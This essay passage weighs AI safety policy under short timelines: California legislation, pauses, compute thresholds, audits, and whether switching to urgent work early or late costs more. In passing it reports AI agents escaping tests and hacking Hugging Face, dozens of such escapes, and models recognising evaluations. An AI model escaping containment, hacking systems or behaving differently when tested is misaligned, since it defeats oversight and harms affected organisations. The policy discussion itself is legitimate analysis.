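Adding rules to a bill already under negotiation can save time. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no specific rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added them during the negotiations, which was much quicker than proposing a new law after ChatGPT became famous. People who had worked on the Act before that could help, even though they had been working on a different problem.

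California also has faster procedures. Moses lists the budget, executive orders, emergency powers and urgency clauses, which need a two-thirds vote. Suppose an ordinary bill has a 60% chance of passing and would apply from January 2028, and a campaigner thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will make it useless by then. The bill has a 30% chance of both passing and applying in time. If an urgent version could apply from June 2027, with only a 10% chance of being too late, it would do better as long as its chance of passing was above 33%, so in this example the extra votes are worth pursuing even if the attempt nearly halves the chance of passing anything.

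The 50% is the middle of the range Lifland and colleagues gave for Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028. Anyone with a much longer timeline should prefer the ordinary bill, because it is more likely to pass.

### Jurkovic's case against slow policy work

On 13 November 2026, Jurkovic argued in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* that most nontechnical people in AI safety were following plans unlikely to pay off within 6 to 12 months, which he thought might be all the time they had. Without a deliberate slowdown, he expected AI to automate much of AI research in 2027, and his median for superintelligence was perhaps early 2028. If the leading company failed to solve alignment during that rapid progress, preventing a catastrophe would in many cases require a pause or a severe slowdown within the year.

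He recommended that most of these people switch to one of three strategies:

- Lobbying AI companies to slow down or pause without waiting for governments.
- Lobbying California for a law or executive order that would slow or pause development.
- Lobbying Congress or the Trump administration, but only if a major incident occurs within six months.

For the third, Jurkovic had in mind something about ten times as severe as a recent attack in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He wanted some technical researchers to continue work on alignment and on controlling AI systems. Others would measure AI progress and companies' use of computing power, because enforcing a pause would require that information.

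His own forecast leaves more room for slow work than his conclusion suggests. By Ord's method, a plan that pays off in early 2028, his median date, keeps about half its value. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) quotes a comment in which Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one-third. At that probability, a plan that takes a year keeps about two-thirds of its value.

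Jurkovic can reply that these fractions are too generous, because the most important decisions may come before superintelligence. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano himself thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause. Even so, for some people, especially those with no talent for lobbying, a slow plan will be more than twice as good as the best fast one.

Jurkovic counted only 15 full-time staff working on AI safety legislation in California, which surprised Moses. If the count is right, the case for joining them is strong now but will weaken as more people do.

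### Companies or governments

Moses replied to Jurkovic four days later. California's progress encouraged him, but he thought that passing a new law in time would be much harder than passing one on the usual schedule, though not impossible. A reader, Raemon, questioned the aim, because he expected the next few models to be safe and feared that safety requirements would be a minor obstacle when the real need was to slow down training.

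Hashim and colleagues argued against the despair about legislation that forecasts like Jurkovic's had encouraged, though they did not name him. They agreed that federal law looked unlikely if only a few months remained, but two new bills in Congress had some chance, and more members were calling for bans on recursive self-improvement. They thought the states offered the best chance of legislation. They quote the journalist Kelsey Piper, who warned that anyone who gives up on legislation has to rely on AI companies to slow themselves down, which she called "a terrible plan".

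Earlier that month, Irving (2026) had made the opposite case in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, arguing that a company can pause on its own terms much more easily than several companies can agree on a common definition of a pause. The company could move staff to alignment or products, and resume training if its rivals didn't follow. No legislature has to vote, so the lead time could be very short.

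But companies have little reason to accept large limits. A political organizer who now advises an AI safety group says in *I was Zohran's campaign manager* (themayadecline, 2026) that any rule strong enough to reduce the risk of extinction will also reduce profits. Anthropic had just sold shares to the public, and the organizer thinks this makes profit its main incentive.

Anthropic's next step partly supported both sides. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to an experimental 14-day wait between developing a model and using it to improve later models. He also proposed that the law should require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated how much each measure would delay two milestones if companies kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress:

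| Measure | Delay to a Superhuman AI Researcher | Delay to Top-Expert-Dominating AI |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians with wide uncertainty. Lifland also estimated that delaying a pretraining run by six weeks, while research continued, would gain only two or three days. Working through companies can produce a commitment in weeks, but a commitment to this delay would not by itself give California time to pass an ordinary bill. The longer wait might gain enough time for an urgent bill, because each month of delay also makes the last useful starting date a month later.

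Campaigns to put public pressure on legislators take time to prepare. In *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, Gates (2026) thinks the window for slowing AI is probably short, and points out that organizing people and turning donations into results both take time. One small campaign, described in *We're Going to Send California 23,552 Calls To Delay Superintelligence* (Ben AI Safety, 2026), planned backwards from May 2027, the earliest date it thought superintelligence was at all likely. Its schedule leaves more than half the calls to the final month, so most of the effort will be wasted if the legislature has decided by then.

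### Windows that opened again in 2026

After one chance to make policy is missed, another often comes. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but Constantin (2026) reported in August that the company now wanted a stronger law (*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The attack on Hugging Face had exposed a gap in the law. State officials said the incident did not meet its threshold for reporting, according to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Wiener thought Newsom should have signed the original bill.

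In September, after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had added to public alarm, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety recommendations by 16 November, less than two months later. The recommendations were to cover a "kill switch" like the one in the bill Newsom had vetoed (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*).

*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes recommendations that went further than SB 1047. They include mandatory outside oversight during training as well as deployment, state power to order an emergency shutdown, and authority to cap recursive self-improvement. Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, promised to move quickly on legislation in January. But one group wanted Newsom to act before then by calling a special session or using his existing powers (*Leaders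 Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January*, Newsroom America, 2026).

This is good evidence for Kingdon's advice about preparation. The agencies could work quickly because Wiener and others had already spent years on shutdown powers and outside audits, and the defeated bill was ready to use as a proposal. Anyone who gave up on policy work after the 2024 veto would have missed the chance to improve that proposal.

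President Trump also responded, signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with leading AI companies on 29 September. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The accord produced deadlines within about three months, far sooner than a normal law could have. It also left companies to police themselves, an approach that founders and investors in San Francisco welcomed warmly, according to KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump's Calls for the Industry to Police Itself*.

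The same month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development. Such a bill would have attracted much less notice before the year's incidents, but it has not become law and is still far from having majority support in Congress.

All these policy windows opened while people still controlled AI and the incidents were limited. They show that a campaign can survive one defeat, but they are no reason to expect another window before every future deadline. Kingdon's windows can also open on a schedule, as with Becerra's inauguration, and campaigners can prepare for those with more confidence than for a scandal.

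### What a late start loses for good

SB 1047 would have required annual audits from 2026. A law passed in 2027 can require audits from then on, but nobody can then inspect the models and safety practices of 2026 as they were. Lawmakers need such evidence to write better rules. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify* that acting too early may entrench ineffective policies, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. They see SB 53 partly as a way to collect evidence before lawmakers write stronger laws.

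They also warn that California's first choices, such as which companies to cover, will shape its approach for years. An early rule may lock in the wrong measure. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) argues that people worry too much about such mistakes. She thinks regulating AI too much would do tiny harm compared with regulating it too little, and that badly designed rules would often just slow development. Her argument is weaker for a rule that doesn't slow development and makes people feel safer than they are. But California passed a modest law in 2025, and officials still recommended a much stronger one the next year.

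Commitments may also be harder to win once an industry has more money to fight them. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, describes how SB 53 lost safety and liability provisions after technology companies lobbied against them. Hashim and colleagues report that Anthropic was worth $1.3 trillion when it went public in November 2026, and its new shareholders stand to lose money if a law stops it from training better models.

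However, the California record does not show a steady loss of opportunity to make policy. In 2024 the industry was much smaller, but it already had enough allies to help defeat SB 1047. Eight of the state's members of Congress intervened in the debate. Two years later the companies were far richer, but so many people were alarmed that Newsom reversed his position on the kill switch. An industry's growing power makes rules harder to pass only if public support for those rules does not grow faster.

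Federal law could more abruptly end the chance to make policy through the states. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes a federal proposal from June 2026 that would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years in return for strong outside audits. If AI transforms the world within those three years, such a block would in practice be permanent. The threat remains, although one of the new bills in Congress would set a national minimum, which would normally let states go further. Moses also notes that a Justice Department task force is targeting California's AI laws in court.

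Losing control of AI would be the hardest loss to reverse, because an emergency shutdown works only while people can still find the system, switch it off and keep it off. In September, five state legislators, including Wiener, wrote to the leading companies asking for immediate action. Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) thought AI would probably advance faster than governments could respond, and said that voluntary steps should not replace laws.

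International agreements may need the earliest start. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, much longer than the United States' lead over China, so the two countries would probably need a deal. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. If Lifland is right, negotiators who wait for a catastrophe to create the political will may begin after the systems they want to limit are out of control.

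## What happens when unready techniques are rushed into use

A campaign that starts late may still win a law, but the law can only require techniques that already exist. If nobody has worked out how to show that a model is safe, lawmakers who need a rule this year will settle for whatever companies can do this year. Switching too early can have the same result, because campaigners who think they have only months left may persuade a government to write an immature method into law. If transformative AI then takes another 15 years, companies may be using that method for most of that time.

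This harm can therefore add to both costs in the threshold formula. Suppose a campaign group starts with the student's costs of 1 and 4, which give a threshold of 20%. If bad rules add 1 to each cost, the threshold rises to 2 / (2 + 5), or about 29%.

### How a bad rule does harm

People take fewer precautions when they believe that somebody has already dealt with a danger. Governor Newsom's office promoted SB 53, California's 2025 AI safety law, partly for its whistleblower protections. But Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for them. An engineer who had heard only that the law protects whistleblowers might report a danger and then discover that it did not cover their job. Without the law, the engineer would probably have been more careful.

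A rule also becomes harder to change once companies have hired staff, written procedures and bought software to comply with it, because a better rule would make them pay again. Companies that already comply may defend the old rule because it burdens new competitors.

Rushing a technique into use can also hold back better ones. Suppose a government had required companies in 2024 to detect harmful requests with sparse autoencoders, a tool that Google DeepMind cut back on in 2025 after a much simpler method did better. Companies would still have had to pay for the worse method, and anyone developing a better one would have had few customers.

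False assurance can cause harm within weeks, however soon AI arrives. The other two effects do most of their damage over years, so they matter mainly if timelines are long.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they understand the harms, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was lead in petrol. Carmakers had designed engines around leaded fuel and refineries had been built to supply it, so removing the lead meant changing both.

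Collingridge recommended making decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and correct easily, rather than waiting for certainty. For an AI law, this means lawmakers should decide at the start who can change it and how long a change will take.

### Why lawmakers counted operations

Lawmakers have often decided which AI models a law covers by the computing power, or compute, used to train them, measured in arithmetic operations. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. SB 53 applies to "frontier models", which took more than 10^26. Its definition, quoted in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run.

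Compute was an attractive measure because models trained with more of it had generally been more capable. Only rich companies could afford large amounts of compute, so a high threshold would spare universities and most start-ups. SB 53 lists qualities that officials should look for in any new definition. Developers should be able to tell before training whether the law will apply to them, the definition should be simple, and outsiders should be able to verify the result. Tests of a model's abilities do badly on advance notice because they can't be run before the model is trained.

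When SB 53 passed, some lawyers expected its threshold to cover too many models over time. The law firm Orrick noted in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) that better computing technology and heavy investment could push more models above it.

### Powerful models below the threshold

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, revealed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. LessWrong commenter backslashN adds in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that this total includes reinforcement learning, which California also counts.

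Anthropic probably still falls under SB 53, because a company needs only one frontier model to be a frontier developer. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's largest models may have used more than 10^26 operations. But some duties apply to each model separately. According to the National Law Review, developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model. A Claude model below the threshold does not need one, however capable it is, though Anthropic publishes safety reports on its models anyway.

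Kaplan's figures also cast doubt on how well outsiders can verify compute. He wrote that public estimates for Claude models had typically been too high. Nesov had guessed that the Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations, but now thinks several of them took less than 10^26. Anyone relying on his earlier guess would have wrongly placed those models above California's threshold.

More models will fall below the thresholds as training methods improve. Nesov guesses that new methods in 2026 roughly tripled what a developer gets from each operation. A model that once took 3 × 10^26 operations would then take about 10^26. Another tripling would reduce that to 3.3 × 10^25, well below California's threshold but still above the EU's. Two more would reduce it to 3.7 × 10^24, below the EU's too.

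The weakness also affects plans for international agreements. One proposal, Plan A, would publish advances in training methods, assuming that inspectors could monitor every computing cluster large enough to use them. The commenter backslashN feared that unmonitored clusters might soon be large enough, or already were. Another commenter concluded that secret projects would be easier than Plan A assumes, so a pause could not last as long. Nesov was less worried, because he thought matching Anthropic's best models would still take at least 10^26 operations.

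Other measures also have problems. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies set limits partly by pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Loss is measured before reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving science problems, so two models with the same loss could have very different abilities. Kaplan welcomed shared measures but listed three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss. A legislature that replaced compute with loss now could repeat the mistake.

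### Who can change the number

The EU and California thresholds differ in how easily officials can correct them:

| Law | Threshold | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | The European Commission, unless the Parliament or the Council objects |
| SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | 10^26 | A state agency, by regulation |
| SB 53 | 10^26 | The Legislature, by passing another law |

The Commission can also apply the stricter rules to a model below 10^25 if it judges the model to be as capable or influential as those above. It can therefore deal with a surprising model without waiting for a new law.

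California's Department of Technology has to review SB 53's definitions every year, but it can only recommend changes. Its first report is due on 1 January 2027. It stopped taking public comments on 1 June 2026, six months before Kaplan published his figures, although it can still consider the figures itself. If the Legislature takes up a bill that January, the new threshold will probably not apply until January 2028.

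Lawmakers had considered a faster method. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the state's attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the bill covered, but lawmakers replaced this power with the yearly report, according to a California Assembly analysis. SB 1047 would have let the Government Operations Agency set the thresholds from 2027, according to the text in ETO AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*.

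Newsom warned in his message vetoing SB 1047 that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. He also wrote that any effective framework "needs to keep pace with the technology itself", according to the California Assembly. The law he signed a year later also relies on model size, and officials have less power to update it.

Correction becomes even harder when other states copy a law. Ziosi and colleagues note that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. If those states copied a flaw, three legislatures would have to fix it.

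### Audits on a four-week deadline

The audits promised under the White House accord show how a late start limits what people can do. On 3 December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists two more requirements for the same date: each company must form an internal safety team and announce a plan for technical safety controls. By 31 January, each must have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

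Each company must hire an auditor at least a month before its standards are due. The standards are internal, so a company with weak standards could pass an audit more easily than one with strict standards. The pledges are voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

Auditors can already check whether a company followed its own safety procedures, who has access to its most powerful models, and whether it recorded and reported incidents. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators about as much access as its internal risk assessors have. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that these evaluators track how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

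Auditors can also test some dangerous abilities. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an industry report from the Frontier Model Forum, describes one kind of test in which novices work through a simulation of key steps in a biological attack, some with a model's help and some without. The difference in their success rates shows how much the model helps.

Showing that a model lacks a dangerous ability is much harder. Failure on a hard test suggests a limit to the model's ability, but a pass shows only that its ability is at least that high, so the auditor needs a harder test. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* points out that companies justify releasing models partly by upper limits on their abilities, while the tests that could establish those limits are running out. By early 2025, the funder Open Philanthropy had already warned that capability evaluations were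 not on track to play the role policymakers expected.

No audit can yet establish that a model will behave well in every situation. Models also increasingly recognize when they are being tested, which makes their behavior in evaluations a weaker basis for safety standards.

Even skilled auditors with good access may not reach a clear answer. METR studied Anthropic for eleven weeks and found that much of the evidence Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to combine it. A public statement that a company has "passed an audit" would hide that uncertainty.

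Auditors also have few established rules to follow. According to de Boer's *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*, the state's registry of auditors does not have to be fully running until January 2029, though Newsom has told state agencies to speed this up. If companies hire auditors before the registry is running, they will gain experience that the state can use in writing its standards. The danger is that the state will copy whatever the first auditors happened to do.

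### Whether a weak rule is better than none

Supporters of early rules can reply that even a weak law gives lawmakers something to improve. SB 53 is good evidence for this. In November, a year after it passed, state officials recommended replacing companies' own standards with baseline standards set by the state. The Governor of California says these would apply to all AI companies, which could close the gap below 10^26. But the Legislature has not yet acted on the recommendations, which came after dozens of incidents in which models escaped from tests.

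The benefit of a weak rule depends on how it affects the chance of a better one. Suppose a strong law would prevent 10 units of harm a year but could not take effect for two years, while a weak law would prevent 3 units a year starting now. Without the weak law, the strong one has an 80% chance of passing. Over four years, waiting for the strong law would prevent an expected 16 units of harm (80% of 20).

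The weak law would prevent 6 units in the first two years. After that, lawmakers would either replace it with the strong law, which would prevent another 20, or keep it and prevent another 6. Passing the weak law first is better if the chance of replacing it is above 29%, so it can be worth passing even if it makes the strong law much less likely.

If transformative AI arrives after two years, the strong law comes too late and scores 0, while the weak one scores 6. Short timelines therefore strengthen the case for an imperfect rule, if it prevents some harm.

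False assurance can reverse this result. Suppose the weak law makes companies and the public so complacent that it causes 1 unit of harm a year. The weak law is then worse than no law if AI arrives after two years. Over four years, it is worth passing only if it raises the chance of the strong law from 80% to more than 91%.

The reply also fails if a weak rule legally prevents stronger ones. A federal law that blocked state rules for three years could stop California from fixing its threshold, even if everyone in the state agreed on a better number. Review clauses help only if somebody has to act on the review. Lawmakers who expect their first attempt to be wrong can let a regulator change technical details, as the EU did with its threshold, or make the rule expire on a set date unless they renew it. But if the legislature cannot agree on a replacement by then, there may be no rule at all.

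## Is a late switch really harder to recover from?

Many people in AI safety think that switching too early is easier to undo than switching too late. Someone who moves to fast work too soon can return to slow work once it is clear there is time, but someone who moves too late cannot get the lost time back. If this is right, C_early is small and even weak evidence of short timelines justifies a switch.

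The argument has three steps:

1. If timelines are long, there will be time to move to slow work later.
2. If timelines are short, people must do near-term work now.
3. Switching too early is therefore the mistake people can recover from, and the better one to risk.

In *What timelines to act on*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Delaney argues that people can move from short-timelines work to long-timelines work more easily than the other way round, because long timelines leave them time to plan again. One reader put this more bluntly, writing that if timelines are long, "there isn't much cost to doing work later rather than now", and if they are short, "work has to be done now".

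Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote in a comment on Ord's *Broad Timelines* that he expects work aimed at short timelines to remain fairly useful if timelines turn out to be long. He thinks work aimed at long timelines is usually less useful if they turn out to be short. Google DeepMind's interpretability team fits his description, since its skills carried over when it changed direction. But Delaney himself makes an exception to the first step, because some slow plans, such as building a community, "cannot be speedrun at the end".

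### Whether there will be time later

Suppose transformative AI is 12 years away and a theory needs eight more years of work. The team working on it could leave for up to four years and still finish in time if it could restart immediately. If it needed 18 months to reassemble, it could leave for only two and a half years.

The team also has to notice that it switched too early. Someone who switched in 2026 because AI seemed likely by 2028 may, in 2028, reasonably expect it by 2030. Two or three such postponements would use up all the spare time.

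Work that compounds is harder to resume without loss. In 2009, Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. Ord writes in *Broad Timelines* that more than 10,000 people have joined in 17 years, and that together they have had thousands of times the impact he would have had alone. Founders who start such an organization three years late lose the three years when it would have been largest.

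Forethought reports that the effective altruism community has historically grown by 10 to 25% a year, and thinks similar growth could continue for another 10 or 20 years. That figure is for the whole movement, not for AI safety alone. If a community growing at those rates stopped recruiting for three years and then resumed, it would look like this after nine years:

| Annual growth | Size without a break | Size with a three-year break | Shortfall | Growth needed to catch up within three years of resuming |
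|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 times today's | 1.8 times | 25% | 21% a year |
| 25% | 7.5 times today's | 3.8 times | 49% | 56% a year |

The percentage shortfall is the same whether AI arrives in 2035 or 2045, so longer timelines do not reduce it. It would shrink if the field's growth was going to level off anyway, perhaps because there were no more jobs for newcomers. Urgent work can also attract people, in which case switching to it would not stop the growth.

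Slow work may also have to compete for staff when people want to return to it. Heyes and Kapur (2022), in *The Precautionary Principle when Project Implementation Capacity is Congestible*, model an organization that can carry out only one project at a time. New projects keep arriving, and each expires if the organization does not start it soon. A postponed project may never start, or may start only by delaying a newer one.

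Suppose a research group puts off a theory project worth 6 to run urgent tests. A year later, someone proposes a new project, and the group has time for only one of the two. If the new project is worth 8, the group takes it and the theory project expires. If the new project is worth 4, the group returns to the theory project and loses the new one. Either way, it loses the less valuable project.

Heyes and Kapur find that the benefit of "keeping the desk clear" rises with the expected importance of future projects. The benefit falls if those projects would also gain from waiting, because a postponed project then has less competition. AI safety projects will probably become more important as AI becomes more powerful, which is a reason to doubt that anyone will return to the slow ones. But AI that can do research would let the group run several projects at once.

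Campaigners also cannot simply regain the public trust they lose after a false alarm, although the evidence on how much they lose is mixed. The first step is therefore most convincing for an individual with useful skills and a project that can wait. It is much less convincing for a team that will break up, a movement that was still growing or a campaign that has staked its reputation on a date.

### Whether near-term work must start now

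The shortest timelines strengthen the case for switching only if the new work can produce results in time. Suppose a student would need a year to produce useful safety tests, and a third of the probability assigned to short timelines is for AI arriving within that year. Switching would achieve nothing in those cases, so a C_late of 4 falls to about 2.7. With a C_early of 1, the threshold for switching rises from 20% to 27%.

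Money has the same problem. Forethought expects that if AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, funders will struggle to find good uses for tens of billions of dollars, because new organizations and researchers need time to get started.

Other work can wait because AI may soon do it better. One group of AI strategy researchers recommends postponing questions that will matter only late in the transition to advanced AI, such as how to divide resources in space or write laws for superintelligent agents. They guess that the world's capacity for this kind of research will be 100 times greater in about five years, though it could take from 18 months to 15 years. Until then, they would study the decisions people have to make first, such as how to keep checks and balances working as governments adopt AI.

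A reader agreed with the reasoning but thought it justified a smaller change. If there is a 50% chance that AI will do far more work on a question before anyone needs the answer, human work on it today loses about half its expected value. At a 90% chance, a project would have to be about ten times as good as the alternatives to be worth doing. The reader thought people could rarely be more than 90% confident that this would happen, because AI might improve at engineering long before it improves at philosophy, or the companies that own it might not share it. One of the researchers replied that 90% confidence was not hard to reach for questions that matter only long after AI has become very capable.

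The same reasoning applies to how a field divides its work among questions. If each doubling of effort on a question adds the same benefit, a question with a 50% chance of being left to AI should get half as much work as an equally important one that AI won't help with, and a question with a 90% chance should get a tenth as much.

However capable AI becomes, it cannot do all the work that has been put off. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that some challenges will come before there is any aligned superintelligence to help. Some solutions are also feasible only in advance, including reforming slow-moving institutions and agreeing to share power after AGI. Countries are more likely to agree to share power while none of them knows who will be ahead.

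This debate bears on both early and late switches. If AI will soon finish a theory that a student abandons, the student loses little by leaving, which supports the first step of the argument. If AI will soon write better safety tests than the student could, the student also loses less by staying with the theory. Neither point applies to someone building a coalition or earning officials' trust, because that work depends on other people and has to proceed at their pace.

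### Irreversible choices in economics

For 50 years, economists have studied how to choose when one option is hard to undo. The first studies, Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974), were done separately and dealt with nature conservation. Henry considered whether to destroy public forest for a ring road around Paris. He proved that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind risk.

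An example with invented numbers shows why. Clearing a forest for farmland is worth 100. Preserving it is worth 200 if it turns out to contain something valuable, which has a 40% chance, and nothing otherwise. Preservation is worth 80 on average, so a simple comparison favors clearing the forest.

Now suppose the owner can wait a year to find out what the forest contains, and the delay would reduce the value of the farmland to 90. The owner will then preserve the forest if it is valuable and otherwise clear it, so waiting is worth 0.4 × 200 + 0.6 × 90, or 134. OECD's *Quasi-option value* defines quasi-option value as the gain from waiting compared with the better of the two immediate choices, which is 34 here.

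Robert Pindyck's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) applies similar reasoning to companies. A firm that builds a factory cannot get its money back, so by building it gives up the option to wait for more information about prices. The firm should count the value of that option as part of the factory's cost. Pindyck and Avinash Dixit developed this theory in a 1994 book.

Switching early and waiting each close some options, so the advice to keep options open doesn't by itself favor either. A student who leaves a thesis may lose the degree, and one who stays may lose the chance to influence decisions about AI in the next year. People who use option value to defend an early switch treat fast work as the choice that keeps options open, like preserving a forest that could still be cut down later.

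Pindyck (1998) studied a similar conflict in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*. A government that makes companies install pollution controls cannot recover the money if the pollution proves harmless, but if it waits, it may be unable to undo any damage the pollution does. He writes that these two irreversibilities "work in opposite directions".

In his models, uncertainty always favors waiting. In one example, the pollutant never decays. A government that knows exactly how the pollution will build up should act at once, but with some uncertainty it should wait until there are 6.7 million tons, and with four times as much uncertainty it should wait until there are 16.2 million. This is because a policy commits the government to its entire future cost, while a short delay adds only a little more pollution.

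A student's position is partly similar, because leaving gives up a whole degree while staying another month delays the safety tests by only a month. However, AI may have a final date after which action is useless, whereas the pollution in Pindyck's models builds up gradually and has no such date. Pindyck also thinks his assumption that none of a policy's cost can be recovered may be too extreme.

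OECD notes that delay gains nothing if it brings no new information, and the student also needs that information in time to use it. In March 2026, Ord thought the uncertainty about timelines was very unlikely to disappear until transformative AI was upon us, leaving time for only the crudest responses. METR's assessment in November changed forecasts by years, so people can learn something useful before transformative AI arrives, but they can't count on getting such news when they need it.

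### How long each mistake lasts

A permanent loss can still be smaller than a partly recoverable one. Suppose a team loses 10 units by switching early and later recovers 80% of that, leaving a loss of 2. If it would lose 1.5 units by switching late and recover none of them, the early switch is still worse. The third step of the argument considers only whether people can recover and omits how much they lose.

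Suppose the student expects decisive evidence about timelines in six months and can change course then. The decision now depends on the harm from being wrong for those six months, plus any damage that lasts afterwards. Call this total e if the student leaves and timelines are long, and l if the student stays and timelines are short. By the same steps as before, the student should leave now if the probability of short timelines is above e / (e + l).

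If six months' delay loses a quarter of the original C_late of 4, l is 1. If an important decision about AI comes within those six months, l could be the full 4:

| Cost of leaving for six months (e) | Threshold if staying costs 1 | Threshold if staying costs 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1: the student can return easily | 9% | 2% |
| 0.5: returning loses half the value of the thesis | 33% | 11% |
| 1: the student cannot return | 50% | 20% |

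People who call early switching recoverable have the top row in mind, and in that case they are right to recommend a low threshold for switching. In the bottom row, the student should wait for the evidence unless short timelines are already more likely than not or fast work could influence an imminent decision.

People can also overestimate how likely they are to return. *Timelines to what?* was written by someone who is on a four-year leave of absence from a master's degree and will probably not go back. That may be the right decision, but anyone who counts a leave of absence as fully reversible should allow for the chance that they won't go back either.

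### Forethought's estimates of leverage

Size also depends on how much good the same effort does in each world. In January 2026, Mia Taylor and William MacAskill compared three scenarios in a research note for Forethought. In each, AI fully automates AI research by a different date:

- End of 2027: a leading US company probably gets there first. AI improves very quickly afterwards, with few governments prepared and no binding international agreements.
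- End of 2035: the United States probably still leads, but China might. Institutions have had a decade to get used to AI.
- End of 2045: the two countries are equally likely to lead. The safety field has had 20 more years to learn and grow, but may have less influence over whoever builds the AI.

Preventing an AI takeover does more good if the future without one would be better. Taylor and MacAskill therefore multiply the reduction in takeover risk by the expected value of the future without a takeover. To estimate that value, they each guessed four probabilities and multiplied them: that no group of fewer than 20 people ends up controlling almost everything, that the world avoids other catastrophes, that people with good enough values have power, and that those people don't go wrong as they refine their values or bargain with others. A value of 1 would mean a near-best future.

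| Date of full automation | Taylor's estimate | MacAskill's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

MacAskill's and Taylor's estimates of the future's value differ by a factor of three to five, mainly because MacAskill is much more pessimistic about people's values. But both give 2035 the highest score, about 30 to 50% above 2027 and 55 to 90% above 2045. The greater risk that a few people seize power lowers the score for 2027, and the greater influence of authoritarian governments lowers it for 2045. The top of the 55 to 90% range seems to reflect a calculation error, since Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to 0.16, which would put 2035 about 75% ahead on her figures instead of 93%.

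If someone could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario, they would have to cut it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario to do as much good. Forethought gives different advice for different resources:

| Resource | Scenario with the highest leverage |
|---|---|
| Direct work on takeover risk by experienced people who can start now | Nearer 2027 |
| Money to reduce takeover risk | Nearer 2035 |
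| Work to improve the future if there is no takeover | 2045, tentatively |

Experienced researchers and policymakers can probably reduce risk enough in the 2027 scenario to make up for that scenario's lower value. Money is easier to spend well with more time, and may eventually pay for large amounts of AI labor. Work to improve the future helps only if people avoid a takeover, and Taylor and MacAskill think people are more likely to avoid one on longer timelines.

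They call the note rough and say they have limited confidence in its methods and conclusions. They describe many of their probabilities as "illegible guesses" and admit that they could have put 2027 first if they had made the estimates on a different day. Their more useful point is that anyone comparing timelines should consider how good the future would be, as well as how much risk they could remove.

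*Timelines to what?* weights the periods differently. It starts with Greenblatt's estimate of when people will make the most important decisions about AI, which places 15% of the importance before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. It then triples the weight of the years before 2029, because fewer people are working on the problem and the situation is easier to predict, and divides the weight of the years after 2036 by three. The years before 2029 then have about 44% of the total weight.

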